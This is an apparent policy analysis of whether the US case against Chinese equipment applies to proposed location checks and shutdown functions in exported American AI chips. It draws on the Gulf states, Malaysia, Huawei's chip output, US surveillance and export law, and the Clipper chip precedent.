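The Gulf states had little choice of supplier if they wanted chips on that scale. A US official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. The Emirati deal alone could involve more than twice as many chips, and better ones. The Gulf states' acceptance of American oversight therefore shows that they wanted the chips more than they wanted to avoid the oversight, but not that they trusted it.

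Gulf states also kept Chinese suppliers in other parts of their economies. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and mobile operators in the Emirates built their 5G networks partly with its equipment. A Gulf government can give up Chinese equipment in the buildings that contain Nvidia chips and still use it elsewhere.

### Malaysia's hedge

Malaysia has partly addressed American concerns. Since July 2025 it has required a permit to export or tranship advanced American AI chips, with 30 days' advance notice to the authorities. This lets the Malaysian government look for smuggling under its own law before any American check on the chips themselves.

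Malaysia's reported hedge with Chinese chips is less substantial than it first appeared. On 19 May 2025, deputy minister Teo Nie Ching announced that the country would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in a national project by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry said the government was not involved in the project. Huawei told Bloomberg it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia.

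American pressure may explain the retreat. A week earlier, the Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls, then softened the wording. A Malaysian company that bought Chinese chips to protect itself against US control therefore risked US penalties.

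## Whether the US case against Chinese equipment applies to US chips

A foreign government could use the American case against Chinese equipment as a reason to refuse American AI chips. The argument runs as follows:

1. The United States rejects equipment when a rival state's supplier has the technical means to misuse it and the state can compel the supplier to do so. It does not wait for proof of misuse.
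2. A required tracking or shutdown function would give Washington such means over exported chips, and US law can compel American companies to cooperate.
3. Foreign governments will apply the same standard.
4. They have alternatives to American chips, or soon will.

Chips with these functions will therefore be politically hard to sell. Every step of this argument has some truth, but the argument is much stronger against a shutdown function than against a location check, and its weakest step is the one about alternatives.

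### Proof and remedy in the five cases

US officials did not have to prove misuse by the Chinese state in any of the five main cases, and their responses varied widely.

| Case | Public evidence of misuse | Main US measure | What happened to equipment or services in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei and ZTE | One detailed allegation, about Australia in 2012, that outsiders cannot check | Ban on new approvals; removal from subsidised carriers' networks | Subsidised carriers must remove it |
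| TikTok | ByteDance staff looked at journalists' data; no known transfer to the state | Forced sale | The app still runs, under a joint venture |
| Cellular modules | None | Limits on Pentagon purchases from Quectel | Owners keep it |
| Solar inverters | Deye apparently disabled some in a commercial dispute; no known link to the state | Ban on new foreign-made models | Owners keep it and still get updates |
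| Port cranes | Modems that ports had not ordered; no known breach | Confidential Coast Guard security directives | Ports keep it and can buy more |

American courts have accepted this standard of proof when Congress sets it. The Supreme Court required only a reasonable inference that China might demand TikTok's data, and the D.C. Circuit had earlier found that the TikTok law satisfied even strict scrutiny.

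But the government ordered removal in only one case, where other suppliers existed and Congress eventually paid small carriers for the work, so "rejects" is too strong a word. The remedies match the cost of replacement more closely than the strength of the evidence. The Deye shutdown is the best public evidence that a Chinese manufacturer can disable its customers' equipment, yet owners may keep Deye's inverters. Ports depend on a single Chinese state company for most of their cranes and got the mildest treatment.

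A government that copied American practice would therefore probably stop buying new American chips for sensitive sites if it had another supplier, but keep running the ones it already had.

The word "rival" needs qualifying too, because the newer listings cover products from every foreign country. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) says they do not single out a country on their face but are widely understood to target China. An American ally could use the same wording to restrict all foreign-made data-centre chips without calling the United States an adversary. It could then exempt suppliers that promised to build a factory, much as the FCC did with routers.

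The FCC's October 2026 decision on two video devices with HiSilicon chips is the closest precedent for refusing a product because of a chip inside it. Smalley reported that the FCC quoted HiSilicon's marketing, which described chips "designed for the surveillance market" with built-in face detection, and that FCC chairman Brendan Carr called the products potential spyware. Face detection is an ordinary feature in a security camera, and Smalley mentions no instance of misuse. A foreign regulator could quote Nvidia's description of its location software in the same way.

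### What a location signal would add

A location check gives nobody control over a chip. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says the software could not slow a chip down, switch it off or read what it was computing, and that a chip would keep working even if its owner moved it to another country. This fairly describes a check that only times a signed reply.

The information still has some value, because the number of chips in a large data centre and the names of their users are often secret, even though its address rarely is. The fund says companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion. The June 2026 text did not guarantee that, because the Commerce Department could keep its own record of chips and users. How much the US government learned would depend on the department's rules.

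Disclosure matters because it lets the owner monitor and limit the function. However, the US does not treat disclosure as sufficient, since the FCC restricted new inverters even though manufacturers advertise their remote connections.

A location check delivered as software would use an update channel that already exists. Anyone who can sign Nvidia's firmware can do far more through that channel than report a chip's location. A buyer worried about Washington's influence over Nvidia should worry first about the channel, which would remain even if Congress dropped the bill.

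### What US law can compel

Surveillance law gives the US government considerable power over American companies. The PRISM programme relied on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allowed the government to order communications providers to hand over foreigners' messages. A court approved the general procedures but not each target. In 2024 Congress extended such orders to many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. This would apply more naturally to a cloud company than to a chip designer that cannot access its customers' machines. The Cloud Act of 2018, which Congress passed after Microsoft's Dublin case, also covers data stored abroad.

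It is less clear that a court could make Nvidia write a shutdown function. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in San Bernardino, California. Apple publicly refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court ruled on whether such an order was legal. Yahoo fought surveillance orders in a secret court and lost in 2008. Both companies were able to argue before a judge, which a Chinese company apparently could not do.

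Export law is the more direct threat to a foreign buyer. The Commerce Department can require licences for software and technical help as well as for chips, and it bars companies from servicing products they know were exported illegally. In May 2025 it told the main suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. Synopsys, one of those suppliers, told its staff there to halt sales and services. Chinese engineers lost support for tools they relied on, and this didn't require a shutdown function. The department lifted the restriction about five weeks later as part of a trade deal.

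The contrast with Chinese law is also weaker here. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the department's export decisions from most of the law that courts normally use to review federal agencies. A Malaysian data centre that lost its supplier's support could not simply ask an American judge to decide whether the department had acted reasonably.

Nvidia would not need new hardware to harm a customer. It could withhold updates to its drivers, the software that lets a computer use its chips. The existing drivers would continue to work, but the customer would miss security fixes and eventually be unable to run newer AI software. Some of Nvidia's optional software is more restrictive. For example, a product that divides one chip among several virtual machines reduces performance if it cannot obtain a valid licence.

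American chips therefore already meet much of the standard that Washington uses to exclude Chinese equipment. If a supplier's capability and a government's power over the supplier were enough to rule out a product, they would rule out an untracked Nvidia chip too. With a location check, officials would also know where the chips are, which could help them choose whom to cut off. A shutdown function would expand Washington's power much more, because an owner who could otherwise run old drivers for months would lose the chips within seconds.

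### Who would apply the same standard

China has already applied an argument similar to the US case against Chinese equipment to Nvidia's H20 chip, though probably more to protect its own chipmakers than because it fears tracking. Russia cannot legally buy the most advanced chips, so its objections would cost Nvidia almost nothing.

Allies would have to decide how far they trust the US government. During the Huawei campaign, a country that accepted Washington's distinction between democracies and authoritarian rivals could keep buying from Cisco. Trust in Washington has since fallen in parts of Europe, but that is more likely to lead allies to set conditions on US chips than to ban them. An ally might ask for audits instead of tracking signals at military sites, or require a local company to approve firmware updates.

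Governments that trust neither side can treat both more evenly by testing every supplier's equipment. Since April 2025 India has required manufacturers of internet-connected security cameras to submit hardware, software and source code to approved laboratories. Reuters reported that officials were mainly worried about Chinese spying, but the rule also applies to Western and South Korean companies. Under a similar rule for AI chips, laboratories would examine the location software and the much larger body of firmware around it.

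Another option is to divide the risk. According to a 9 December headline on Techkoll, the Swedish technology site that published *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), Malaysia was building two separate national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese. A headline is weak evidence after the confusion over Malaysia's earlier Huawei project. If it is accurate, Malaysia is responding to foreign control by avoiding complete dependence on either power, which leaves room for American sales.

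Huawei's chips would also fail the standard the US applies to Chinese equipment, because Huawei has to obey China's National Intelligence Law and its chips need firmware and drivers, as Nvidia's do. A buyer in Jakarta or Nairobi that applied this standard consistently would have to refuse both companies' chips, so in practice it will have to decide which government worries it less.

### Chinese chips in late 2026

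The argument about alternatives depends on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and Huawei is a long way behind. The best recent comparison is by the research group Epoch AI. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the computing throughput of the Ascend 950, Huawei's main chip for 2026, at about one-seventh that of Nvidia's B300. It is also about half that of the H100, which Nvidia started shipping in 2022. They estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia about 6 million. The difference in total computing power is roughly the product of the two gaps:

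4 × 7 = 28

Somala and Bye round this to about 25 times.

Output has nevertheless grown quickly. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* still puts Huawei's capacity at 200,000 chips a year, a figure from 2025. If Epoch's estimate is right, Huawei now makes more than seven times as many, and anyone arguing that foreign buyers have no alternative to US chips should use the newer number.

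Most of those chips will probably stay in China. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu relied on Huawei's own data, and the company acknowledged that Nvidia's share was hard to establish. The claim is plausible, but higher sales would be weak evidence that customers prefer Ascend, because both governments have limited Nvidia's deliveries.

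If Huawei exported a tenth of its 2026 output, it would ship 150,000 chips, with the throughput of about 75,000 H100s or 21,000 B300s. The first US approvals for G42 and Humain each covered the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are similar to B300s, so Huawei's total exports would be too small to replace the chips allowed under either approval.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its planned SuperPoD system joins 8,192 chips, which on the same figures gives it the throughput of about 16 Nvidia racks with 72 B300s each. Somala and Bye note that the connections between distant chips in such a system are slower. Software written for Nvidia's chips also needs work before it runs well on Huawei's.

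A successor, the Ascend 960, is due to go on sale in 2027, and Huawei has been exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain around four years behind through 2030, mainly because American export controls keep the best chipmaking machines out of China. To get around this, Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits, but the technique will not reach Ascend chips until 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to start stacking its own. Forecasts that far ahead could easily be wrong, especially about Chinese machinery, but these cover the years when tracking rules could be in force, since final American rules are unlikely before late 2027.

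Whether a buyer has an alternative also depends on what it needs the chips for. A ministry that wants to run an existing model for its own staff might need a few thousand chips and could manage with Ascends, if it was willing to risk American penalties for using them. A company that wants to train a leading model or rent out computing power at scale has no Chinese substitute. Buyers with small, sensitive systems therefore have the strongest reason to refuse American access and the easiest way to do so, but they account for a small part of Nvidia's business.

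### Could tracking increase sales?

The strongest counterargument is that a location check would make export licences easier to get. The CAIS Action Fund adds that broad restrictions support China's claim that the United States is an unreliable partner. A government has more reason to seek other suppliers if the United States refuses to sell it chips than if the chips it buys must respond to a timing signal that checks their location.

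Whether sales rise depends on how many buyers gain permission and how many walk away. Let *a* be the share of proposed sales that officials approve now, *b* the share they would approve for tracked chips, and *d* the share of approved buyers who would refuse tracked chips. Sales rise if:

*b*(1 − *d*) > *a*

If approvals rose from 50% to 70%, Nvidia would sell more as long as fewer than 29% of approved buyers refused. If approvals rose only to 55%, the limit would be about 9%. These percentages are invented, because nobody has published estimates of how much approvals would rise or what share of approved buyers would refuse (*d*). The nearest guide to *d* is the Cloud Security Alliance's survey after the Snowden disclosures, in which 10% of respondents reported a cancellation, but cloud customers could switch more easily than buyers of Nvidia's best chips can.

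But nobody has promised that *b* will rise. The same defence bill contains the AI Overwatch Act, the source of the 18-month ban on sending China the most powerful chips, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). It also contains the Match Act, which limits exports of chipmaking machines, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026). A foreign buyer could reasonably see the package as tighter controls with one more condition attached.

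This reply is convincing for China, where buyers would not get a licence for the best chips even if they accepted tracking. It is less convincing for Malaysia or Indonesia, where officials say they are worried about smuggling and location checks could plausibly increase sales.

The same reasoning could extend to a shutdown function, since an official who can stop a chip might grant a licence to a less trusted buyer. But *d* would also rise, because the buyer would have to give Washington power over its data centre to get the licence, and the buyers with the most alternatives would refuse first.

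### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried to sell technology with built-in government access before. In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen. The government kept the encryption method secret. Companies could choose whether to use the chip, and AT&T built it into a device that attached to a phone.

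In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to defeat the government's access. Each call carried a block of data that investigators needed to identify the key. The receiving chip checked this block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with Blaze's equipment. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators could not recover the key.

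Nvidia uses Clipper as a warning that built-in access helps hackers. The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users shut the government out, but it did not let strangers in. It is good evidence that officials can misjudge how well such a mechanism will work, but weaker evidence that criminals would take the mechanism over.

Clipper also failed commercially. The government was the main customer, and the project had effectively ended by 1996. The administration had made Clipper devices easier to export than other strong encryption, but a foreign company had little reason to buy a phone whose keys American agencies held. It could use encryption from another country, or PGP, a free program available since 1991.

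The government then tried to trade export permission for access more directly. From January 1997 it let companies export stronger encryption for two years if they committed to developing products that let the authorities recover keys. Some companies accepted, but customers showed little interest in the products. The government dropped the condition for that level of encryption in 1998 and lifted most of the remaining export limits in 2000. This precedent gives reason to doubt that easier licences will make buyers accept American access.

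The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison between location checks and the Clipper chip. It argues that a location check needs no new hardware, cannot read anyone's data and would be an open process run by companies, whereas Clipper relied on secret algorithms. The point about data is the strongest, because Clipper was meant to let officials read what users wanted to hide, while a location check reports roughly where a machine is. A shutdown function is closer to Clipper, since both have customers buy a product that officials can use against them.

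The markets also differ, because a Clipper customer could get equally good encryption elsewhere for free, while a buyer who switched away from US AI chips would lose a lot of performance. The Clipper case therefore suggests that customers reject government access when an equally good alternative is free, but it doesn't show how much performance they would give up to avoid that access.

### Three hypothetical chips

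Nvidia could export a chip with no new function, on condition that inspectors visit the data centre and count the hardware. The American case against Chinese equipment would give a buyer almost no additional reason to refuse. The visits would give nobody a new way to access the machines, and the operator could escort the inspectors and limit them to checking serial numbers. A government might still dislike having American officials in a sensitive building, but it could ask its own officials to do the count and share the results. The buyer would still depend on Nvidia's drivers and on export licences, as it does today. Most allies and many non-aligned states would probably accept audits, though China would be unlikely to admit inspectors freely.

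The US case applies less clearly to a chip whose location signal the buyer can inspect. The buyer could check whether the installed software matches the source code, as Britain's inspectors tried to do with Huawei's. It could also set its gateway to allow the location check and block all other traffic to the supplier.

To make such a check more trustworthy, engineers could pick a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each number the server sends, which would leave no room in the signature for a hidden message. Many methods allow several, so a chip designed to leak data could send out a little by choosing among them. The buyer could also negotiate how precisely the check locates the chip. The CAIS Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). Even at the speed of light, confirming that requires a reply within about half a millisecond (2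 × 80 / 300,000 seconds), so the trusted server would have to be in the same area. If the supplier placed the server farther away, the check might confirm the country but not the city. The Heritage Foundation claims only country-level precision, which is often enough for export controls.

A strict reading of the FCC's inverter decision would still count against this chip, because the chip communicates with a foreign supplier and a later update could change what it sends. Lithuania's law on power plants is a better model for buyers because it targets remote control by suppliers, which a location signal alone would not give Nvidia. An ally or a non-aligned government could accept the chip in commercial data centres and ask for audits at defence sites, where operators often keep machines off the internet anyway. The US case supports inspecting the chip and limiting its updates, but not a general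 refusal to use it.

If the US government controlled a working shutdown function in exported chips, almost all of the US case against Chinese equipment would apply to them. It would apply more directly than it does to Chinese inverters, because the FCC worries that Beijing might order a company to misuse a function, whereas the US government would control the function directly. A promise to use it only against smugglers would resemble Huawei's promise to refuse improper orders. Inspecting the chips would not help much either, because it cannot reveal who will be giving the orders in five years.

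The damage could also be large. If the same authority controlled all the chips the Emirates hope to import, up to 500,000 a year, a single order or stolen signing key could stop most of the country's AI computing at once. Hospitals, banks and ministries that depended on it would have no quick replacement.

Some governments might buy such a chip anyway, because Huawei could not supply comparable computing power in the quantities they want. But they would have good reason to keep essential services off it and to fund a replacement, even a slower one. Allies that removed Huawei equipment on US advice would find the purchase especially hard to defend at home, because that advice was not to rely on a supplier's promises when a foreign government could overrule the supplier.
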